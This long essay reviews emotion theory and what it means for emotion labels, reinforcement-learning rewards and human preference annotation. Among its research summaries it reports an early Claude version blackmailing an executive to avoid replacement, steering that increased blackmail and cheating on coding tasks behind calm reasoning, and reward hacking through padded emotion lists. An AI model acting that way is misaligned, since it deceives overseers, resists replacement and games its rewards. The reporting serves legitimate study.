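The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks much of the dispute is a misunderstanding. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he separates innate behaviors from emotion concepts. Circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus produce the innate behaviors, such as laughing, vomiting and the smile of real enjoyment, which tightens the muscles around the eyes. People learn emotion concepts, such as "anger", and store them in the cortex. Byrnes suggests that Ekman is mostly describing the behaviors and Barrett the concepts.

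He compares this to anatomy. Everyone has the same muscle at the base of the thumb, but only some languages have a common word for the bump it makes. Studying those words wouldn't refute findings about the muscle.

Byrnes also explains why each side keeps declaring victory. Any correlation above zero between faces and situations refutes the claim that expressions are arbitrary customs, and any correlation below one refutes the claim that each emotion word corresponds perfectly to an innate program. The real correlations lie in between. Asking people to match a face to a story about anger tests the first claim well, but it teaches them the category that the second claim is about. Free sorting doesn't teach the category, but it tests the first claim less well.

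Byrnes's reading fits the Fore results well. Fore participants called the sad face "angry" in one study but could match it to a death in another, which is what we would expect if they recognized the expression but had different concepts or words for it. Ekman's own remark that everyday words needn't match basic emotions also supports this reading.

The reconciliation works less well for Ekman's larger claims, which go beyond innate behaviors. He says that anger is a family with a clear boundary, in which a particular expression, bodily response and pattern of brain activity tend to occur together. Barrett denies that any such package exists, though she can accept that vomiting and freezing are innate. This is a real disagreement, and the weak correlations between faces and feelings favor Barrett.

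The innate behaviors don't match emotions one-to-one either. Ekman reports that amusement, relief and pride in an achievement all produce the same smile. A reader of Byrnes's essay comments that people sometimes laugh from nerves. A labeler who recognizes a behavior that occurs in several emotions still doesn't know which one the person is feeling.

Emotion concepts may also change what they describe, unlike the concept of a thumb muscle. In Byrnes's example, people in a culture that expects sleepiness after a death may become sleepy because they expect to. He accepts that learned predictions can trigger innate behaviors, but still thinks the behaviors can be studied separately. Barrett might reply that the two are too entangled in adults to study separately. She has called Byrnes's version of the view she opposes a caricature, and said that she also rejects weaker versions.

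The philosophers Andrea Scarantino and Paul Griffiths propose a more limited compromise in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*. They argue that anger as a whole is not a biological kind, but that some forms of anger may be. A sudden flash of rage at being held down could have an innate program, while resentment over a contract might not. This would explain why infants in Japan and the United States made the same expressions when researchers restrained their arms, as Ekman reports, and why adults' expressions are much harder to predict.

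### Three kinds of label set

The theories suggest different forms for an annotator to fill in. In the example of the letter to an employer, reply A's condolences touched the annotator, and then she became alarmed when she checked the leave clause.

| Label set | What she might record about reply A |
|---|---|
| Short fixed list | "Sadness", then "fear" |
| Description in context | "Touched by the condolences, then worried that the email would embarrass her at work" |
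| Many graded dimensions | Sympathy 60, anxiety 50, sadness 40, annoyance 20, and so on |

Basic emotion theory gives the most support to a short list of emotions, but not to the list in its usual form. If emotions last seconds, one word for a whole reply merges several of them, so the rating form should let a rater record a sequence. It should also allow "none", since much of what people feel about a text may be a mood, an attitude or no emotion. A list based on facial expressions may also suit written replies poorly. For example, "fear" is a strange word for a rater's worry about someone else's email, but it is the closest of the six labels.

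Frye and Lindquist argue that a word such as "anger" groups episodes that may have few physical features in common. If so, the word alone omits much of what distinguishes one angry annotator from another, and a constructionist would also want to know what happened, who was judging and what she meant by the word. Descriptions can keep that information, but they are slow to write and hard to compare. They also depend on the writer's vocabulary. Barrett's early participants might have written "bad" where someone else would have distinguished anxiety from depression.

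Graded dimensions allow mixed feelings and gradual boundaries. The annotator could report being both touched and alarmed, which a single pleasantness scale would hide. However, giving each of two replies 27 ratings requires 54 answers per comparison, and people would use the scales differently, as they do with any rating.

A developer who is unsure which theory is right could start by collecting free descriptions and a few graded ratings from a small group of annotators, to see which distinctions different people make consistently. The developer can sort "touched, then worried" into a fixed list afterwards, but can't recover the leave clause from the label "sadness".

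## What emotion categories do as training labels and rewards

Suppose the woman in the letter example asks for unpaid leave and later tells the chatbot, "They said no. I really thought they'd understand." A developer who wants a model to name the emotion in such messages asks 100 annotators to label this one. The label scheme affects what the model can learn.

| Label scheme | What the database might hold |
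|---|---|
| Ekman's six basic emotions | Sadness 75, anger 25 |
| GoEmotions, 28 labels | Disappointment 40, sadness 35, anger 25 |
| EmoNet, 40 labels with intensity | Sadness 1, bitterness 2, fatigue 1 |
| Valence and arousal | Valence −0.6, arousal 0 |
| Open vocabulary | "Let down", "heartbroken", "betrayed" and so on |

Ekman's list of six emotions doesn't include disappointment, and the closest match is sadness. GoEmotions, a 2020 dataset of 58,000 labeled texts, has separate labels for the two. It also has labels for grief, annoyance and disapproval, so real labels would probably be split among more categories than the table shows.

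EmoNet's 40 categories include physical states such as fatigue and mental ones such as doubt. *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2025) applies them to recorded speech. A rater hears a clip, sees one emotion word and enters 0 for absent, 1 for weak or 2 for strong. The table shows what one rater might enter for three of the words.

On scales from −1 to 1, disappointment, sadness and anger might all have a valence (pleasantness) of −0.6, but arousal (energy) values of −0.2, −0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Their average arousal is then about zero, which doesn't match any of the three.

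An open vocabulary keeps every distinction that annotators can put into words, but a developer still has to decide which words count as the same answer. None of the schemes records what the emotion is about, such as whether the woman is sad about her father and angry with her employer, or sad and angry about the leave.

### Rewarding the most popular answer

Suppose the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning. For each message, the system draws one annotator's label at random and gives the model a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Answering "disappointment" earns 0.40 on average, "sadness" 0.35 and "anger" 0.25. A model that varied its answers in the same proportions as the annotators would earn

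0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

so always answering "disappointment" is the best policy. Over 1,000 messages like this one, annotators would choose "anger" about 250 times and the model never would. Hiring more annotators wouldn't change that.

A developer who wants the model to report the split can ask it for probabilities and use a proper scoring rule. This is a reward formula that gives the highest average reward for stating the true probabilities. One example is the quadratic rule:

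reward = 2q(label) − Σ q²

Here q(label) is the probability that the model gave to the label drawn, and Σ q² adds up the squares of all the probabilities it stated. If p stands for the true share of each label, the average reward is

Σ p² − Σ (q − p)²

The model can't affect the first sum, and the second is zero only if every stated probability equals the true share. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, sets the reward to log q(label). The table compares the average rewards for four reports. In the "matching" column, the model picks its answer at random with the probabilities shown.

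| Disappointment, sadness, anger | Matching | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.400 | −0.200 | Minus infinity |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.390 | −0.035 | −1.84 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.345 | 0.345 | −1.08 |
| One third each | 0.333 | 0.333 | −1.10 |

The usual loss for training a classifier is the logarithmic reward with the sign reversed, so a classifier trained on individual annotators' labels already learns how annotators split between the categories. Minority answers disappear when a developer replaces that loss with a right-or-wrong reward, or keeps only the majority label for each example before training.

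Proper scoring has limits too. The last two rows differ very little, so a model needs many labels to learn that the split is uneven. The rule also rewards accurate predictions of the annotators' labels rather than of the woman's feelings. If the annotators couldn't choose "disappointment", the best report would be 75% sadness.

### Merging labels makes people seem to agree

Merging labels after collection has the same effect. The table shows what happens if the developer counts disappointment as sadness, or as anger.

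| Treatment of "disappointment" | Best fixed answer | Its average reward for matching | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate label | Disappointment | 0.40 | 34.5% |
| Counted as sadness | Sadness | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| Counted as anger | Anger | 0.65 | 54.5% |

Merging the categories either way makes the message look much less ambiguous, even though people's judgments of it haven't changed. The choice of merger also determines whether the model learns to answer "sadness" or "anger".

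*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) counts disappointment as sadness. Its benchmark contains 1,000 short scenes in which one event causes a positive emotion in one person and a negative emotion in another. In one scene, Maya wins a raffle and Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff about the result. The labels are joy for Maya and anger for Lena.

They reduced GoEmotions to five positive and five negative labels, partly because some labels differ mainly in intensity, such as anger and annoyance, or sadness and grief. Others involve similar judgments about an event, so love, caring and admiration all became gratitude. Surprise and confusion can be pleasant or unpleasant, so they don't suit a benchmark about opposite emotions. They say reliable annotation would have been infeasible at their scale with all the near-synonyms left in. Ekman's six basic emotions wouldn't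 have worked either, because only one is positive.

These are good reasons for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but they don't make the ten labels a good general-purpose list. In the instructions for generating scenes, sadness requires a loss for which "no one is to blame", while anger requires a wrongdoer. If an annotator labeled the woman's message "disappointed" because her employer had let her down, that label would fit the definition of anger better, but the conversion would still map it to sadness.

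Two annotators agreed closely on the scenes, with a kappa of 0.827 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a language model had written each scene to include a cue for a particular emotion, and the annotators had only five options per person. They also skipped scenes that failed their quality standards. They would probably agree less on ordinary messages, even with the same ten labels.

The best language model, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100, while the annotators scored 93.0. GPT-5.5 recognized only 20% of the cases of joy and mislabeled most of the rest as relief. Part of the gap may come from how the benchmark defines its categories, since it counts a case as relief only when an earlier threat has passed. The human score is also inflated, because the same two annotators had decided the correct answers together.

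A label can also leave out whose emotion it describes. GoEmotions labels each text as a whole, while Chiaroscuro questions are about the emotion of a named person in the text. One classifier trained on GoEmotions scored 79.6 on GoEmotions texts but only 29.0 on Chiaroscuro, with the same ten emotions in both tests.

### Long lists and short lists

The main argument for a longer list is that it covers more of what people feel. Wortman and Wang, in *HICEM*, tried to measure this with 1,720 English words for emotions and related states. They represented each word as a vector, 300 numbers derived from the contexts in which people use it. They measured a list's coverage by finding the label most similar to each word and averaging those similarities. They also built their own lists, called HICEM, by clustering the words and choosing a label for each cluster.

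A second measure, "recoverable information", tests how well a program can reconstruct a word's vector from its similarities to all the labels. In a small user study, ten people used each list to label ten short videos.

| List | Labels | Coverage | Recoverable information | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekman, with contempt | 7 | 0.324 | 0.370 | 0.299 |
| HICEM, short | 15 | 0.458 | 0.520 | 0.232 |
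| HICEM, long | 25 | 0.503 | 0.591 | 0.183 |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 0.430 | 0.592 | 0.157 |
| Plutchik | 32 | 0.461 | 0.620 | 0.150 |

The coverage scores suggest that 15 well-chosen labels can cover as much as the 28 in GoEmotions. Wortman and Wang acknowledge that the comparison favors their own lists because they derived them from the same 1,720 words. A more serious problem is that words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. The similarity between "happiness" and "sadness" is 0.43, but between "happiness" and "joyous" it is only 0.23. By this measure, a list with "sadness" but no positive emotion would cover happiness about as well as GoEmotions covers the average word.

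Recoverable information rises mostly with the length of the list, and the choice of words makes little difference. Fifteen random words scored 0.507, and 25 scored 0.597, slightly more than the long HICEM list. The measure also assumes a perfect annotator who can rate how similar a feeling is to every label, whereas real annotators usually pick one or two labels.

Agreement falls as the lists get longer, but some of the drop would occur even if people saw exactly the same things in the videos, because a longer list gives them more ways to differ. This weakens the case for short lists. A fairer test would merge the answers of people who used the long list into the short list's categories, then compare their agreement with that of a group who used the short list. The difference in time is easier to interpret. The median was about two minutes with 7 or 15 labels and five minutes with GoEmotions.

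Schuhmann and colleagues had people with psychology degrees rate 12,600 computer-generated speech clips using EmoNet's 40 emotion categories. Even among these raters, agreement was very low, with an overall reliability of 0.14, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent ratings. The researchers argue that this reflects the complexity of emotion and not poor annotation, but the figure is consistent with both explanations. Playing some clips twice to the same rater would help distinguish them, because a rater who repeats her own answers but disagrees with her colleagues is probably hearing something different, while one who contradicts herself is unsure or careless.

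The team trained its own recognition models on emotion scores that another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had given to a larger collection of clips, rather than on these experts' ratings. On the benchmark, Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.355 with the experts' ratings, so Gemini's scores determined much of what the 40 categories meant in training.

Developers can choose between lists by asking what they would do differently with each label. If a chatbot should respond to disappointment and sadness in the same way, merging them does no harm. If disappointment calls for help with a second request to the employer, the distinction is worth keeping even if annotators sometimes disagree about it.

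### Partial credit from an emotion wheel

A developer can keep similar labels separate and give partial credit for near misses instead of merging the labels. This requires a theory of which emotions are similar. *EMO-RL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel, which arranges eight emotions in a circle: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation.

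They trained an audio model to name the emotion in recorded speech. The model writes six answers for each recording, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With a right-or-wrong reward, 60% of the accuracy rewards were zero. If all six answers are wrong, none is above average and the accuracy reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore measured how similar two emotions are by the angle θ between them on the wheel:

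similarity = ( cos θ + 1 ) / 2

Neighboring emotions on the wheel are 45 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.85. Emotions at right angles have a similarity of 0.5, and opposites have a similarity of 0. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. A wrong answer gets partial credit only if its similarity to the correct emotion is above 0.7, which limits partial credit to neighbors. The partial credit is the similarity times a multiplier that falls from 1 to 0 during training.

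This can reward an answer that no annotator gave. In the example, if disappointment counts as sadness, 75% of annotators chose sadness and 25% chose anger. The two are at right angles, so answering "sadness" earns 0.75 on average. Disgust lies between them, so early in training "disgust" earns 0.85 whichever label the system draws. "Sadness" becomes the better answer only after the multiplier falls below 0.88. A dataset with one label per recording avoids this exact case, but similar recordings with different labels could have the same effect.

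The wheel also gives a reward of 0.85 for mistaking sadness for surprise but no reward for mistaking sadness for anger. This is odd because Li and colleagues want the reward to teach the difference between positive and negative emotions first, and sadness and anger are both negative.

On MELD, a set of recordings from the television series *Friends*, the wheel reward raised overall accuracy to 62.9%, from 55.4% with the right-or-wrong reward. When every emotion counts equally, however, accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 35.0%, so most of the gain must have come from the more common emotions. In a separate comparison, a model trained on MELD with the wheel also scored higher on two other speech datasets, by 4.1 and 2.3 points.

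Li and colleagues did not test a wheel with the emotions in random order, so we can't tell whether Plutchik's arrangement helped or whether any form of partial credit would have worked as well. Overall accuracy on MELD rose further, to 69.6%, when the model also had to write down the speaker's words and tone of voice before answering.

### Free choice of words, scored by five wheels

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model describe the emotion in a video clip in any words, so the reward must count "joyful" and "happy" as the same answer. The system reduces each word to a basic form, so "happiness" becomes "happy", and then merges synonyms. Finally, it looks the word up on an emotion wheel, which has broad categories at the center and finer ones at the edge, and replaces the word with its broad category.

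The reward compares the resulting set of categories with the annotators' set. Precision is the share of the model's categories that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' categories that the model found:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / ( precision + recall )

If the annotators wrote "disappointed", "sad" and "angry", and one emotion wheel puts "disappointed" under "sad", the correct set on that wheel is sad and angry. Researchers don't agree on a single wheel, so the system does this for five wheels and takes the average.

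| Model's words | Categories after merging | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointed | Sad | 0.67 |
| Sad | Sad | 0.67 |
| Sad, angry | Sad, angry | 1.00 |
| Sad, gloomy, miserable, angry, furious | Sad, angry | 1.00 |
| Sad, angry, afraid | Sad, angry, afraid | 0.80 |

The model can write "disappointed", but on this wheel that word earns no more reward than "sad". Averaging over five wheels may restore some of the difference if another wheel puts the two words in different categories. The reward also doesn't depend on how many annotators chose each word. The correct set would be the same if 4% of them had written "disappointed" instead of 40%.

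Adding synonyms doesn't lower the reward, and a correct extra guess can raise it more than a wrong one lowers it. Adding "angry" to "sad" raises the reward by 0.33, while adding "afraid" to the complete answer lowers it by 0.20. The trained model produced long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues call this reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They fixed it by reducing the reward when the model wrote more words than the annotators.

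On a test of 532 clips, the model scored 62.5 before this training. Ordinary training on the same additional data raised the score only to 62.8, while reinforcement learning raised it to 68.4, or 68.1 with the mildest length penalty. The test uses the same formula as the reward, so some improvement was to be expected. Scores on tests of basic emotions also rose, in one case from 78.8 to 93.8. But the model's scores fell by up to 1.9 points on all four tests of whether a clip was positive or negative. Lian and colleagues think this is partly because it named subtle emotions where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

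They also tried a reward based on an AI judge, which compared the model's written descriptions of a clip in pairs. They used a version of Bradley-Terry to rank the descriptions from these comparisons, and gave those in the top half a reward of 1. Used alone, this reward made the model worse at naming emotions, perhaps because the judge was unreliable.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

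Language models also learn emotion categories that nobody built into a reward. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They fed the stories back in and recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one vector per emotion.

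These vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes. The "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose becomes dangerous.

Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety or sadness and grief, have similar vectors. The vectors vary most along a direction that corresponds to valence, which accounts for 26% of the variation. The next direction corresponds roughly to arousal and accounts for 15%. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. More than half of the variation lies outside these two directions, so the vectors could also capture finer distinctions between emotions.

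To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the team used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and calculated Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used for chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Against an activity that was previously an even match, the steered activity would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

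Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes effects on more serious behavior. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the early version's rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had similar effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly.

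This is good evidence that the model's emotion concepts influence what it does, but it doesn't support either side in the dispute about human emotion. The team chose the 171 words and asked for stories about each one, so they were bound to get 171 vectors. They point out that the same method would work for many other concepts, and that a much simpler analysis of the words might reveal a similar structure.

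The model learned these concepts from human writing. Ekman and Barrett would both expect people to write differently about anger and sadness, whether the difference is innate or learned. A model that predicts text well would need to represent that difference. The vectors can't show whether angry people share a bodily response or a pattern of brain activity, which is what the two sides disagree about. Anthropic also says the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

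### Recognizing an emotion and replying to it

EMO-RL and AffectGPT-RL reward a model for naming the emotion that annotators chose. A reward for conversation has to score replies, and an emotion label doesn't determine which reply is best. The woman whose employer refused her leave might want sympathy, a second letter or an explanation of her contract. Knowing that she is disappointed could help a chatbot choose among these, but neither paper tests whether better emotion recognition leads to better replies.

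The study of Claude suggests that the two tasks are also separate inside a language model. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one the researchers expected in the reply. For example, one user casually mentioned weeks of chest pain. Vector activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with activity just before the reply. The later activity predicted the reply's emotional tone much better than the earlier activity did.

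Steering doesn't show what training on emotion labels would do, though, because it changes the model's activity directly. Anthropic suggests that training a model to suppress emotional language might teach it to hide the underlying state, but doesn't report a test of this. In the programming tasks, steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A classifier that labeled only the text, or a reward based on that classifier, could miss the desperation.

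A direct test would train one of two identical chatbots to label users' emotions accurately. Both would then answer new messages, and the people who wrote those messages would judge the replies. Ideally, they would act on the replies before judging them, because a reply can improve someone's mood by telling them something false. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for making the user's next message more cheerful, reply A in the letter example might do well because it falsely promises two weeks of paid leave. The woman might not discover the error until her employer read the email.

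## When the form of the question changes the answer

A label can lose part of a reaction only if the annotator had a definite reaction to begin with. The annotator in the letter example may have ended up unsure which reply she preferred. If she has to choose a winner, she might notice that the two emails request different amounts of leave and pick B. If she sees only A, she might think mostly about the condolences and give it a 4. She may have formed a new preference each time, rather than having a single preference that both forms recorded badly.

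Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that someone forms while answering and that therefore depends on how the question is put. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best, but the usual way of training a reward model assumes that one of the other two is right.

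### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
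| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone with a settled value for each bet should put the higher price on the one they chose. But students priced the long shot higher 83% of the time when they had chosen the safe bet and 94% of the time when they had chosen the long shot, so knowing which bet they chose was little help in predicting which they would price higher.

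Carelessness would also have produced reversals in the other direction, but students who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. The reversals were not confined to weak preferences either. After each choice, students rated the strength of their preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Ratings for choices of the safe bet averaged 3.10 when the students' later prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they agreed with it, so a graded comparison would not have shown which preferences would reverse.

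Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually by too little, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing between bets. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The sizes of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and the sizes of the prizes affected only which bet they priced higher.

The effect persisted when students played for real money. Fourteen students played their bets on a roulette wheel after answering every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic provide an interview transcript for a student who chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His repeated answers to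 either question alone would suggest that he had a stable preference, but which bet he seemed to prefer depended on the question.

Economists tried hard to make the reversals disappear. According to Slovic, the reversals persisted despite larger payoffs and clearer instructions, and vanished only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. When another experiment replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This suggests that people focus more on dollar amounts when the question is about dollars.

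That is a reason for some caution about the price labels that Whitfill and Slocum collected. The prices had to agree with the annotators' choices, but asking for dollar amounts might still lead annotators to overstate differences with a cash value, such as two weeks of paid leave, relative to differences in tone.

### Seeing one option or two

People can also reverse their preferences when the scale stays the same. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe an experiment about hiring a programmer in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 against $31,200. When each person saw only one candidate, the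 candidate with better grades got the higher offer, $32,700 against $26,800.

Hsee and colleagues argue that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. The students knew what a good grade average was, but few could say whether 70 programs was a lot until they could compare it with 10. Comparison gives such qualities more influence. In the letter example, a request for two weeks of leave may look unremarkable until the annotator sees another reply that asks for three days. The side-by-side judgment would then differ from the isolated one and be more accurate.

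### Ratings against rankings

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons of chatbot responses agree. Crowdworkers rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. The team then checked whether the response with the higher rating had also won the comparison. The introduction gives disagreement rates of 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI model GPT-3.5, but the detailed results suggest that these two figures are swapped.

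| Ratings and comparisons by people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons favored opposite responses in only 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of those where both formats produced a winner. In another 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The cut-points between ratings could explain many of the 27.5% where only the ratings tied, but not the 17.5% where people called the responses equal yet rated them differently.

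People also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three people with a fourth person's verdict, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and wins would score about 56%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person.

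Format may still have had an effect. The table pools three people's answers in each format, which should have removed some random error and raised agreement above 62.7%. But the ratings and comparisons came from separate groups of thirteen workers, so the study can't show that anyone reversed their own preference, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did.

The written explanations make it plausible that the format affected people's judgments. In one case, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. People who rated the two responses separately gave the first a 4 or 5 and the second a 1 or 2, because the second broke nearly all the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second. One of them preferred it because it was more like a riddle and the first was "kind of boring in comparison". The paper's abstract describes the opposite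 tendency, with accuracy mattering more in comparisons, so it is hard to say which qualities each format favors in general.

The format also affected which chatbot looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. The table shows how much each reward model's picks raised the small model's win rate against a reference model, as judged by people.

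| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By separate ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

A developer who tested only by comparison would conclude that comparisons are much better training data, while one who tested by rating would see no real difference, because the 0.7-point advantage for ratings in the bottom row is far too small to trust with 553 test prompts. With a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, each training format won by 3 to 6 points when the test used the same format. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so its biases in each format could explain much of this result.

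### AI judges and irrelevant style

Language models now do much of this judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama and two Qwen models on answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. They first recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The judge changed its verdict in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

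No people took part as judges, so the 35% is not an estimate of how often human annotators would change their minds. It is also not an error rate, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a more confident tone might improve some answers.

A second test dealt with this by telling the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. If two answers followed them equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85 to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. In the direct comparisons, they often chose the answer with the more assertive or elaborate style.

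Separate scoring produced many ties in this test but missed few real differences. Both formats usually identified the answer that followed the instructions. When the worse answer was rewritten in an assertive tone, however, comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. The advantage of separate scoring probably depends on a criterion that a judge can apply to one answer at a time, such as "uses three paragraphs". In Hsee and colleagues' programmer example, by contrast, the relevant quality is hard to judge without a comparison.

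### Answers with no opinion behind them

Annotators may sometimes answer a question without having a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they had given months earlier. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference datasets also contain non-attitudes. They want developers to check whether labels reflect preferences before debating how to combine the labels.

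Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies. Thirty firmly prefer A, ten firmly prefer B, and sixty have no preference and pick at random. A gets about 60 votes, so Bradley-Terry gives it a reward lead of about 0.4, although the lead would be about 1.1 if only the annotators with a preference voted. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not correct this, because A's expected share would still be 60%.

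Asking the same people again would tell us more, because about 30 of them would change their answer. But we would see the same numbers if everyone had a real but wavering preference, with 66 people choosing A 82% of the time and 34 choosing B 82% of the time. Even a third round would barely help us tell the two cases apart, because 37.5% of people would choose A every time in the first case and 36% in the second.

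Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

| Check | What the developer does | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Repeats an item later | No real opinion |
| Framing | Rewords an item without changing its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the positions of two replies | Hasty or careless answering |
| Cross-item | Asks about the same value in different items | No coherent position |

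One suggestion for ratings out of 100 is to treat answers within 15 points of each other as the same. The checks can't detect when each annotator consistently interprets a question in a different way, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive.

The order check matters for the AI labels that Bansal and colleagues collected. They asked GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders, allowing only "(a)" or "(b)" as answers, and recorded "equal" if its preference changed with the order. As a result, 47.1% of this older model's labels were "equal", even though it could not give that answer.

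### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Chen and colleagues used, and found 44 cases where a person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes, such as not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled view.

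These proportions mostly reflect the team's own reasoning. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so they counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as one. But PRISM participants rated up to four responses to the same prompt, so the alternatives could explain the inconsistency: a plain greeting might deserve 100 beside three strange replies and 10 beside three charming ones. The team also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

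To check whether framing changed people's ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. People's two ratings of each pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

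A swing from 100 to 0 is hard to defend, but some of the smaller differences may be reasonable. In another pair, the first request asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them". The second leaves out that condition and asks for detailed steps. An annotator who rated the second as more harmful may have noticed these differences.

### What filtering would remove

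The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the figure is 11.3% according to the results in its appendix. The team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of both, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

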